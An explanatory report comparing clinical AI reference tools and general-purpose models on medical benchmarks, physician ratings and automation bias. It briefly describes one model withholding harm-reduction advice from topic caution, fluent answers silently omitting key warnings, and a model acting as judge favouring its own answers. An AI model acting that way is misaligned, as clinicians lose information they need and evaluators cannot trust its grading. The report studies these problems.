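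The four clinical products had the lowest rates of severe error. As a group, they also had a higher F1 score than the four top-scoring general-purpose models, and their advice changed less when the researchers altered irrelevant details. The clinical products led with or without instructions to be thorough, although these instructions helped the general-purpose models and made the clinical products worse, probably because the companies had already tuned the clinical products to give full advice.

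The ranking among the four products is much less certain, because their differences in severe errors were not statistically significant. Those differences are therefore not a good basis for a hospital to choose between them, although AMBOSS advertises that LiSA came first, with the 2.9% rate and an F1 of 86.15%.

The test is also effectively smaller than 1,100 tasks, because a system that fails on a case will probably fail on several of that case's ten variations too. The researchers put the correlation between versions of the same case at 0.5 to 0.85, so the 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 115 to 185 independent cases.

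Rankings have also changed quickly. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that, in an earlier version of NOHARM, the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases and AMBOSS's LiSA 1.0 made 11.9. GPT-5 made 14.5, and the much smaller GPT-4o mini made 40.1. Both the products and the scoring have changed since then, so the fall from 11.9 to 2.9 does not show that LiSA improved.

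OpenEvidence has been inconsistent about NOHARM. In a press release of 20 July 2026, it advised readers to take the test's results "with a grain of salt" because they had not been peer reviewed. In September it listed NOHARM among the four tests on which Darwin had beaten the general-purpose models.

#### How far to trust the numbers

The marker often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The percentages are therefore better for comparing systems than for estimating how many patients would be harmed. The rankings held up when the researchers left out counselling, referrals or other kinds of action.

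The list of actions may be incomplete. The researchers generated it by asking eight language models for good and bad recommendations, which physicians then reviewed. If none of the models suggested an important step, it may be missing from the list, and systems would not lose marks for omitting it. The true rate of omissions would then be higher than the published one.

NOHARM did not examine citations. It is also unclear how well its results reflect what doctors see. The researchers sent the full test to the clinical products through automated connections that the companies provided. When they typed a subset of cases by hand into the ordinary products, the scores were lower in every comparison they could make. The manual tests were slightly earlier, so updates may explain some of the gap.

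NOHARM is more convincing than MedQA because it keeps 70% of its cases private and publishes only the other 30%. To see what contamination would look like, NOHARM gave two models the published cases and answers. Both then scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the study showed that pattern.

#### What doctors did with the advice

Advice affects a patient only through what the doctor does with it. In April 2026 the NOHARM team had 101 generalist physicians write plans for six cases each. For two cases they could use the internet and reference works but no AI, for another two they had GPT-5.4, and for the last two they could use anything they liked.

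The physicians' plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than the plans of the leading models working alone. When physicians consulted a chatbot, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it, and they often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and GPT-5.4's, apparently because the physicians and the model tended to omit different steps.

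Some of this may come from the set-up. Physicians writing a plan as part of a study have little reason to spell out routine follow-up, but they lost marks if they didn't. Even so, the experiment suggests that a product could reduce omissions by listing what a plan lacks as well as answering the question.

OpenEvidence drew attention to a different result. When physicians could use any tool, more of them chose OpenEvidence than all the other outside chatbots combined. This is good evidence that OpenEvidence is popular, but it doesn't measure whether the answers were safe.

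### When a product declines to answer

A product can also refuse to answer. This protects the patient if the answer would have been wrong, and wastes the doctor's time if it would have been right. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is wrong, $H$ the harm a wrong answer would do, and $C$ the cost of leaving the doctor without one. Refusing is the better choice when

$$p \times H > C.$$

A product should be quicker to refuse a question about a chemotherapy dose than one about taking a drug with food, even if it is equally unsure of both, because a wrong dose is likely to do more harm. Refusing is also less harmful in an office with a pharmacist nearby than in an emergency at night.

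Refusals can distort accuracy scores. If a product answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 72 right, its accuracy is 90% when researchers ignore the refusals and 72% when they count them as failures. The *Nature Medicine* study left refusals out of its overall scores, according to *When Medical AI Benchmarks Move Faster Than Validation*. OpenEvidence's 71.3% in the triage test also covers only the cases in which it recommended a level of care. It gave the right level in about 67% of all 480 clear cases. Both ways of counting are valid, but readers need to know the number of refusals to interpret the score.

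Jia and colleagues reported refusals as a separate outcome. OpenEvidence declined to assign a level of care in 65 of the 960 responses, or 6.8%. All 65 refusals concerned patients who needed only routine care or none, and followed prompts that gave symptoms without objective findings. None involved an emergency, so the refusals probably did little harm.

The refusals also did little to prevent errors. All the underrated emergencies came from prompts that gave only symptoms, and the product refused none of those prompts. It refused to answer about patients who were fairly well, but answered in emergencies where it lacked the information to judge. Asking for the patient's vital signs would have been most useful in those emergencies.

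Contrary Research reports that OpenEvidence gives no answer when the research is inconclusive. If so, it applies that rule loosely, since most of its answers in the comparison with ChatRWD relied on evidence that only partly matched the question.

Some general-purpose models instead hold back because their developers have trained them to be careful with risky subjects. *IatroBench* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4 to score the harm from what an answer leaves out. In one scenario about harm reduction (advice that makes a risky situation less dangerous), GPT-5.2 scored 3.2, while four of the other five models scored 0.2 or less. In another, it scored 4, and no other model scored above 2. GPT-5.2 did much better in most of the emergency scenarios, so caution about the subject is a more likely cause of the gap than a general lack of medical knowledge.

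None of those models is a medical search product, and a tool that admits only verified clinicians has less reason to withhold such advice. But a partial refusal is harder to notice than an outright one, because a fluent answer with the most useful part missing, like the one about apixaban, gives the doctor no sign that they need to look elsewhere.

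## Whether specialised products beat general-purpose models

In June 2026, two groups of researchers published blinded comparisons of how OpenEvidence and general-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude answer real clinical questions. Clinicians gave the general-purpose models higher marks in one study, while physicians preferred OpenEvidence in the other.

### The case for each side

Specialised products can draw on better sources. OpenEvidence has licences with leading journals, whereas a general-purpose model searching the web may get no further than an article's abstract. Its developers also have only one kind of user to please. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that OpenEvidence gives better answers partly because its layout suits clinicians and it provides references. The best independent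 evidence on this side is NOHARM. The four clinical products made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of its cases and the general-purpose models in 8.9% to 24.6%, according to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

Developers of general-purpose models, however, spend far more on training and release new versions more often. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that general models often outperform smaller specialised ones once they are large and complex enough. General-purpose models can also search the web. Retrieval is the main thing a specialised product adds, but it can make a good model's answers worse, as Kim and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

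Specialisation is hard to test on its own because a company can specialise a product by training a model on medical text, connecting it to a medical collection, or just writing careful instructions. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports that most models trained for medicine did no better than several general-purpose ones. But the models also differed in age and size, so the result doesn't show that medical training is useless. Similarly, a comparison of finished products can show which one gives better answers but not why.

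Some doctors use both kinds of system. Adam Rodman, the Boston physician, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general-purpose model for tricky cases. If each kind is better at different questions, the result of a comparison will depend on which questions it includes.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

On 12 June 2026 Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They compared three general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) with two specialised products, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence. They also included Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, as a baseline that any clinician can use for free.

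The researchers used 500 exam questions from MedQA, 500 prompts from HealthBench and 100 real queries from clinicians. OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*. It consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and the system being tested writes the next reply in each. Each conversation has a rubric of what physicians think a good reply should or should not contain, and a language model grades the reply against it. The general-purpose models did better on both MedQA and HealthBench.

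The 100 queries are more informative. Clinicians at NYU Langone had typed them into the hospital's own secure version of GPT while caring for patients. Twelve clinicians then marked the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three of the twelve marked each answer, which gave 1,800 sets of marks. The journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies, gives these results:

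| System | Mean mark out of 4 | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overviews | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

All twelve clinicians ranked the general-purpose models above the two commercial clinical products. The differences among the top three systems were not statistically significant. The two clinical products did about as well as a free search summary, and the differences among these bottom three systems were not significant either.

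The clinicians often disagreed about individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.10 to 0.20. Their marks were within one point of each other at least 89% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems because most marks were probably 3 or 4. The averages are more trustworthy than any single mark because the clinicians' overall rankings of the six systems were fairly similar.

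The raters could also flag an answer as harmful or as containing a hallucination. The systems did not differ significantly on either flag (P = 0.55 and P = 0.42). With only 100 queries and few flags, the test could easily have missed a real difference in safety.

OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with a mean of 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. If its overall mark is an unweighted average of the four scores, the other three averaged about 3.37. Poor clarity therefore explains much of its deficit, but probably not all.

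The raters' notes also point to more than poor communication. A reviewer had asked what kinds of mistake the systems made, so the researchers sorted the notes that raters had left on low-scoring answers. These are the total number of faults and three of the seven categories:

| System | All faults | Safety-critical omission | Disorganised | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 52 | 12 | 13 | 4 |
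| Google AI Overviews | 33 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 20 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Raters noted 12 safety-critical omissions in OpenEvidence's answers and 10 in the answers of the three general-purpose models combined. But the notes were optional, so one or two diligent raters could have written many of them. Several raters may also have noted the same omission.

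The blogger galsapir (2026), in *what did they actually measure?*, objects that the researchers did not examine citations. Doctors use a reference tool largely to find the relevant guideline or study, but answers earned no extra marks for a sound reference. The one query printed in the paper asks for a patient-friendly list of warning signs for back pain, a request that a doctor might well make of GPT but that would be odd to make of UpToDate.

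galsapir also points out that the significance tests covered only the 74 queries that all six systems answered. UpToDate Expert AI's refusals must account for most of the 26 missing queries, and nobody knows whether the ranking would have been the same on those.

### The reviewers' criticisms and the demand for a retraction

The first version of the paper, submitted on 1 December 2025, used only MedQA and HealthBench, with no real queries or human raters. GPT-4.1 marked the HealthBench answers. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had built HealthBench, the model that marked it and one of the leading models being tested. The same reviewer noted that the models might have seen the public questions in training, and called the flaws fundamental. Another reviewer thought the result important enough to publish, with more discussion of its limits. *Nature Medicine*'s editor asked for a blinded evaluation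 by clinicians.

In response, the researchers added the 100 queries and replaced GPT-4.1's marking with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were the three general-purpose models in the comparison, so they were marking their own and each other's answers. The critical reviewer called this an improvement but said that the physicians' marks should be the main evidence, and the researchers agreed. The study's conclusion therefore rests mainly on the 100 queries, although it used 1,100 questions.

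OpenEvidence criticised the paper within days. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Kucharski, the company complained of contamination and said that HealthBench rewards arbitrary choices of style. It gave an example in which OpenEvidence scored 20% worse because its answer lacked a particular email header. As the company also pointed out, the researchers added the real queries only after the reviewers objected. But peer review is supposed to lead to such changes, and the contamination argument doesn't apply to queries that were never public.

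More seriously, the company accused the researchers of failing to disclose a conflict of interest. It said they had asked for programmatic access to OpenEvidence to power a competing product inside their hospital, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. The company sent *Nature Medicine*'s editors a letter, which it shared with Spichak, demanding a retraction and a public apology. Oermann replied that the researchers stood by the study and had disclosed their relevant interests as the journal and the university required.

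The researchers had already collected answers from OpenEvidence in September 2025, so a later refusal cannot have prompted the study. An in-house product would still be an interest that readers should know about. It could hardly have influenced raters who didn't know which system wrote an answer, but it could have influenced the choice of queries. Outsiders can't check that choice because the researchers published only a few sample queries. Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, similarly complained that the sample was limited and non-reproducible.

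No retraction or correction has been reported. Rodman and Ghassemi, who did not work on the study, told Spichak that the real queries were its most compelling part. Ghassemi added that the marking scheme probably favoured general-purpose models because they are more fluent.

### The OpenEvidence queries

Palmer reports that three days after the paper appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers whether they would like to run a new comparison. Less than two weeks later, they posted a preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

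The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, who had sent more than seven million queries between 7 and 14 June. The sample had 100 questions from each of 36 specialties and excluded follow-up questions and tasks such as translating or summarising documents. Claude Opus 4.6 then reworded each question slightly to protect privacy. Physicians rated answers to 620 of the questions, which make up a public set called Real-POCQi.

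Each of the 149 physicians received questions from their own specialty. They saw two answers side by side, in identical formatting and without the systems' names. For each of five qualities, they said whether one answer was much better, somewhat better, or about equal to the other. The main analysis uses the ratings of the 100 physicians who saw only the text of the answers. The other 49 also saw the citations.

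These are the win differences from the main analysis, in percentage points:

| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

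OpenEvidence's lead is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 18.4 to 30.8.

### What a win difference means

A system's win difference against one rival is

$$\text{win difference} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{all comparisons}}.$$

Physicians rated OpenEvidence's answer as more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5's as more accurate in 14.7%, a win difference of 30.3 percentage points. The remaining 40.3% were ties. OpenEvidence therefore won about three times as often as it lost, but it won fewer than half of the comparisons. Each figure in the table is a system's average win difference against its three rivals.

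A system's win difference depends on which systems it is compared with. The four accuracy figures in the table add up to zero because every win for one system is a loss for another. The comparison would produce a winner and a loser whether all four products were excellent or all four were dangerous.

For the same reason, a preference does not show that either answer is right. Suppose a doctor asks how to start apixaban for the 82-year-old who takes ibuprofen every day. Both answers give the correct dose and neither mentions the ibuprofen, but one explains the kidney limits more precisely. A rater could fairly call that answer more accurate, even though following either one could put the patient in hospital. A tie is also ambiguous, because the two answers may be equally good or share the same mistake.

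The physicians had no reference answer. In half of the comparisons, they read a question and two answers and gave five ratings in 127 seconds or less. That is probably enough time for a specialist to spot an obvious error, but not to look anything up. The accuracy figure is best read as specialists' quick impression of which answer was more accurate.

The specialists' impressions also varied. Feng and colleagues report that pairs of physicians agreed 74% to 77% of the time, counting ratings within one step of each other on the five-step scale as agreement. By that rule, two people choosing at random would agree 52% of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for ease of verification.

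### Hidden citations and a low response rate

OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, but the physicians in the main analysis could not see the sources. They had to judge from the text alone whether an answer had authoritative sources and would be easy to verify, so these two rows of the table measure how well sourced an answer sounds. The physicians may have relied on phrases such as "guidelines recommend".

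The 49 physicians who saw the citations gave OpenEvidence a much bigger lead, with a win difference of 59.3 points for source quality and 59.7 for ease of verification. This suggests that doctors like its references, but nobody checked whether the cited articles supported the claims.

OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was also larger in this group, at 35.7 points. Citations do not make the text more accurate, but they may have made it more convincing or shown regular users which answer came from OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues treated these ratings as secondary because of the second possibility. The two groups also contained different physicians, and the confidence intervals overlap, so part of the increase could be chance.

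OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% of them completed the survey. Those who did may think better of the company than those who didn't. About half of the raters had OpenEvidence accounts, and they gave it a win difference of 33.8 points for accuracy, compared with 22.6 among non-users. Familiarity therefore seems to have helped. OpenEvidence also had a clear lead among non-users, but the opinions of the 98.8% of physicians who didn't complete the survey are still unknown.

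The company also helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the study's authors works for OpenEvidence, though two of them, Patel and Jena, had worked with its staff on the JAMA usage study. The statistical plan was fixed in advance, and Feng carried it out without knowing which system was which. The researchers published every question, answer and rating, so other specialists can judge the answers again, which is a considerable advantage over the *Nature Medicine* study.

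### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differed in several ways at once:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real queries | 100, from a hospital's GPT service | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12, with no known matching by specialty | 149, matched by specialty |
| Ratings | Each answer marked alone, from 1 to 4 | Two answers compared |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
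| OpenEvidence | Typed into a browser, probably in February 2026 | Programmatic access, June 2026 |

Each side won on questions from its own users. Clinicians probably ask GPT for different things, such as a handout for a patient, and companies tune their products to the questions they receive. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer. The random sample of 20 questions in the preprint doesn't support this. None is longer than about 30 words, and one is only about the "management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

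Feng and colleagues also had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, which did not come from OpenEvidence's users. OpenEvidence still led, but its win difference for accuracy fell to 14.1 points (confidence interval 3.3 to 25.3). The source of the questions may therefore explain some of its lead, but it doesn't explain why the ranking reversed.

Marking answers one at a time can produce a different winner from comparing them in pairs. Suppose system A scores 4 on six questions and 1 on four others, while system B scores 3 on all ten. A wins six of the ten comparisons but averages 2.8 against B's 3.0. This could happen if OpenEvidence were usually a little better and occasionally much worse. But that explanation doesn't fit well either, because OpenEvidence still had a positive win difference for accuracy, of 9.6 points, when Feng and colleagues counted only the ratings of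 "much better" and "much worse".

Specialists may notice errors that other doctors miss, and doctors reading about an unfamiliar field may rate fluent prose more highly. That would favour general-purpose models when doctors rate answers outside their specialty. Neither study tested this by giving the same answers to specialists and non-specialists. But the language models that Feng and colleagues used as extra judges, which have no specialty, also generally ranked OpenEvidence first.

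The general-purpose models can't have caused the reversal by getting worse. Two of the three in the later study were newer versions, and the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was in both studies. Gemini had the highest average on the hospital's queries, well above OpenEvidence. On OpenEvidence's queries, however, physicians rated OpenEvidence as more accurate in 40.6% of their comparisons, and Gemini had the lower win difference. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but nobody outside the company can tell because it doesn't number its versions.

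While revising the *Nature Medicine* study, the researchers replaced all three general-purpose models with newer ones. They report using OpenEvidence in September 2025 and February 2026 but don't say which answers came from which month. If the answers to the public tests, MedQA and HealthBench, came from September, the study compared an older version of OpenEvidence with models released months later.

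The way the researchers accessed OpenEvidence is a more promising explanation. The clinical companies did not offer programmatic access to Oermann's group at NYU, so the group typed in every query by hand and copied out the answer. Feng and colleagues used programmatic access because copying from the web page can spoil the formatting or cut off text. Such errors would lower an answer's marks for clarity and completeness, and OpenEvidence scored badly on clarity. The clinical products' scores in NOHARM were also lower when researchers typed the cases by hand.

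If the browser version gives worse answers, the *Nature Medicine* result is closer to what doctors get, and the preprint describes a product that most of them never use. If the only fault was in the copying, the preprint's result is closer to what doctors get.

Length affects ratings, but it doesn't account for OpenEvidence's lead. Its answers were about as long as Gemini's and Claude's, and its win difference for accuracy was 35.9 points when its answer was longer and 17.2 when it was shorter. GPT-5.5 probably came last largely because it gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. When its answer was longer, its win difference rose to about zero (+2.1). Doctors might still prefer a shorter answer when a patient is waiting.

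A reviewer of the *Nature Medicine* study suggested matching the answers for length or format. The researchers declined because length and layout are part of what a clinician gets from a product. That choice is reasonable for deciding which product to use, but it makes it harder to tell whether the losing products' answers had worse content or were just presented badly.

The most likely causes are the source of the questions, the method of access and changes in OpenEvidence. Researchers could distinguish between some of these with little work. The answers to the 620 questions are public, so the twelve NYU raters could mark a sample on their own four-point scale. If OpenEvidence still came first, the marking scheme could not be the cause. Researchers could also enter the same questions on OpenEvidence's web page and have physicians compare those answers with the ones obtained through programmatic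 access.

Neither study describes the products as they are now, because both predate OpenEvidence's September models and the latest general-purpose ones.

### Language models as judges

Having physicians rate answers is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, objected to HealthBench's use of this method, telling Palmer that language models tend to "reward family resemblance".

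Feng and colleagues tested the objection by having GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 compare the same pairs of answers that the physicians had seen, also without the systems' names. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, although physicians had ranked it last on both. All three models also tended to give more extreme verdicts than the physicians did.

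The researchers measured how similar two rankings were with Kendall's tau. Four systems form six pairs, and tau counts how many of those pairs the two rankings put in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{6}$$

A tau of 1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over the five qualities, tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. Combining the three judges into a jury did not help, as the jury averaged −0.067.

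A judge can score this low and still pick the right winner most of the time. On accuracy, the physicians ranked OpenEvidence first, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5. A judge that also put OpenEvidence first but reversed the other three would agree with the physicians on three pairs and disagree on three, giving a tau of 0. Tau can't be negative if the judge agrees about first place. The jury's average is negative, so it must have failed to put OpenEvidence first on at least one of the five qualities. The same is true of GPT-5.5 as a judge.

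Tau also somewhat understates how well the judges did. The physicians put Claude ahead of Gemini on accuracy by only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error, but tau penalises a judge for reversing that order as much as for reversing two very different systems. The researchers also set the models to do only minimal reasoning before answering.

This is a good reason to give little weight to the *Nature Medicine* study's HealthBench scores, where GPT-5.2 came first by about nine points according to galsapir. A vote among three judges only partly cancels their bias towards their own answers. But similarity between the judges and the models they marked can't fully explain the general-purpose models' lead, because those models also did better on the hospital's queries, which people marked.

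Language models seem to judge answers better when physicians have first decided what a good answer must contain. The model that graded answers in NOHARM had a list of these requirements, and its grades agreed well with physicians' grades. HealthBench works similarly, so its quality depends heavily on what its rubrics contain. If a rubric asks for an email header, even a fair judge will mark OpenEvidence down for leaving it out.

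### Doximity's comparison

Companies also publish their own comparisons. During a legal dispute with OpenEvidence, Doximity collected 1,315 side-by-side ratings of its assistant, DoxGPT. In Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians rated DoxGPT's answer best in 61% of comparisons, OpenEvidence's in 26% and ChatGPT's in 10%. The two companies had sued each other, with claims of corporate espionage, and settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

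Doximity's figures don't show whether physicians preferred DoxGPT or OpenEvidence when comparing the two, because Doximity does not say how many comparisons included OpenEvidence. Physicians compared DoxGPT with one other tool of their choice, so DoxGPT was in every comparison and OpenEvidence in only some. If OpenEvidence was in two-thirds of the comparisons, it won 39% of those. If it was in half, it won 52% and beat DoxGPT.

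The ratings were also much weaker evidence than either June study. The physicians typed their own questions into both products, so they knew which was which. All of them were Doximity members, and the company paid them. They had to pick a winner even when the answers were nearly the same, and in 67% of comparisons they rated the difference as almost nothing or slight. Some of their reasons for preferring DoxGPT were unrelated to medicine, such as faster replies and the lack of full-screen advertisements.

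## Whether clinicians can check the answers, and what the rules assume

All of these products make mistakes, so using one safely depends on the clinician catching them. Medscape, a medical website with its own AI assistant, tells users that final decisions "should always rely on your professional judgment". Citations are supposed to make it possible to catch mistakes. In their review of OpenEvidence, Philip and Kurian write that its citation links reduce the risk of error by letting users verify information.

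This argument works only if the clinician can get hold of the cited article, has time to read it, knows enough to judge it, and actually opens it.

### Getting hold of the article and finding time to read it

A licence that lets OpenEvidence search the full text of a journal does not necessarily let its users read that journal. Doctors at a teaching hospital can usually read subscription journals through the library, but a doctor in a small practice may see only the abstract. If that doctor asks about the 82-year-old's blood thinner and the exception for failing kidneys is in a table inside the article, they can't check it. UpToDate Expert AI largely avoids this problem because it answers from UpToDate's own pages, which subscribers can read.

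No published study appears to have counted how many of OpenEvidence's citations an ordinary user can open in full. A librarian could find out in a few days by trying to open a random sample from outside a hospital network.

Time is a bigger obstacle than access. Lotan and colleagues collected about 33 citations per answer. At five minutes per article, reading them all would take two and three-quarter hours, which defeats the purpose of a product that answers in five seconds. Reading one article is often enough to confirm a dose. The average user sends about 40 questions a month, so reading one article for each would take a little over three hours a month, which is manageable. But the doctor has to choose the right claim to check, and five minutes is a long time during a consultation.

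### Judging the article

Many of the questions that doctors send to OpenEvidence fall outside their specialty, where, as Jeannot notes, the answers are hardest for them to check. An emergency physician can compare a dose with the drug's label as well as any specialist can, but needs more knowledge to notice that a newer trial has overturned the cited one, or that specialists stopped using the drug years ago. Neither fact appears in the cited article, so the physician could read all of it and still miss the problem.

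### Whether clinicians open the sources

There seem to be no published figures on how often clinicians open the articles that OpenEvidence cites. The company could probably work this out from its usage records. A click would not prove that someone read the article, but a very low rate of clicks would show that clinicians rarely check the answers against the cited articles.

The indirect evidence is not encouraging. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, OpenEvidence had a larger lead in accuracy among physicians who could see citations than among those who could not. This may mean that a list of references convinces people who don't read them.

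Even a clinician who opens every source will miss some errors. Checking citations helps catch invented references and unsupported claims, such as the dangerously high dose that the Wisconsin pharmacists found. It does little to catch omissions, such as the missing warning about ibuprofen, because an omission has no citation to check. Most of the potentially severe errors in NOHARM were omissions.

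In *Engaging With Medical Evidence in the Age of AI*, the editorial JAMA published with the usage study, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross also warn that a citation is not validation, according to Jeannot. Their warning is somewhat more persuasive because the JAMA Network earns money by licensing its articles to OpenEvidence.

The editorial also asks whether ready-made summaries help young doctors learn or spare them the effort that develops clinical reasoning, which is not yet known. The heaviest users graduated within the past ten years, and Nonalgorithmic points out that their clinical judgement is still forming. Doctors who never learn to appraise a trial will be worse at checking answers later.

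### When doctors follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. It can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine did not prompt them to act.

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested how far wrong advice misleads doctors who know that language models make mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group got suggestions without errors, while the other got suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of the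 participants in each group consulted the suggestions.

According to Bhargav Patel, who writes the newsletter *AI-Rx*, three of the six cases contained errors, and physicians who got the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The reported effect was a reduction of 14 percentage points, more than the raw gap of 11.6, presumably because the researchers adjusted for other differences. Their first-choice diagnosis was also right less often, by 18.3 percentage points.

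Each error probably had a larger effect than these averages show. If the mistakes affected only the three cases that contained them, the average score on those cases fell by about 23 points. Nearly a third of the participants did not consult ChatGPT, so those who did presumably lost more.

However, the trial does not show that doctors do worse with a language model than without one. Patel attributes the gap to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to ChatGPT. The gap combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice, and doctors working alone might have scored somewhere in between. The trial also used a chatbot, so it can't show whether links to sources would have helped doctors notice the mistakes. No product on the market is likely to be wrong in half of all cases, but each error might be more likely to mislead doctors when errors are rare, because a long run of good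 answers gives them little reason for suspicion.

Doctors also fail to use good suggestions. In the NOHARM experiment, physicians left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Telling doctors to be more sceptical could therefore prevent some errors and cause others, so they need a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Paragi's *OpenEvidence* (2026), a personal assessment written for doctors and students in Louisiana, recommends that doctors form an opinion before asking. This easy precaution gives them something to compare the answer with, though it helps least on questions outside their field, where they may have no opinion.

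### Effects on decisions and patients

The study by Hurt and colleagues, which used five cases that doctors had already managed, is the best-known attempt to measure whether OpenEvidence changes decisions. Four physicians rated its answers from 0 to 4. The averages were 3.75 for relevance, 3.55 for clarity and 3.35 for supporting evidence, but only 1.95 for effect on the clinical decision. Paragi lists these ratings, although it conflates the study with a separate one of doctors in training.

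That low score may mean that the doctors' original plans were right, or that the product's answers tend to match whatever the question implies. A retrospective study of five cases can't show which explanation is right, or whether the patients would have fared better.

The separate study, registered as NCT07199231, follows resident doctors at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts who use OpenEvidence. It is observational, so it will be hard to distinguish the product's effect from differences between the residents who use it a lot and those who don't.

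No randomised trial appears to have measured what happens to patients when their doctors use OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI or a direct competitor. The closest is the NOHARM experiment, which used written cases. According to OpenEvidence, when the physicians could use any tool, they used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of responses and all other outside AI tools in 19.8%. Because the physicians chose the tool themselves, the experiment does not isolate OpenEvidence's effect.

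Doctors don't always find out when a tool has failed them, which weakens OpenEvidence's argument that this popularity is evidence of quality because "Physicians do not return to tools that fail them". If one answer in every 50 were seriously flawed, a typical user would receive about ten flawed answers a year. Some would be obvious, but a patient who bleeds three months later may go to a different hospital, and the doctor may never connect the bleed with the answer.

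Other medical uses of AI also lack outcome data. Medical Economics' *JAMA* (2025) reports that an expert group led by Derek Angus of the University of Pittsburgh found little evidence of real-world value for nearly all uses of AI in health care.

### Does a reference work need a trial?

Some people would say that a reference work shouldn't have to prove that it improves patients' health. Hospitals buy textbooks and journal subscriptions without asking for a randomised trial, because these only inform the doctor's decision. On this view, the products should also be compared with what doctors would otherwise do, which is often to rely on memory or a quick web search. Companies update the products faster than anyone could finish a trial, so demanding a trial of every version would leave doctors with outdated ones.

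This is a good argument against requiring a trial for each update, but the comparison with a textbook is weak. An editor checks a textbook page before publication, and any of its thousands of readers can report an error, whereas a generated answer may have only one reader to notice a mistake. EBSCO, which publishes DynaMed, states in its *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions* that licensed medical professionals have reviewed the information on its websites, except for "Output that may be generated for you". A generated answer also responds to the doctor's exact question, so it feels more like a colleague's advice than a textbook chapter does.

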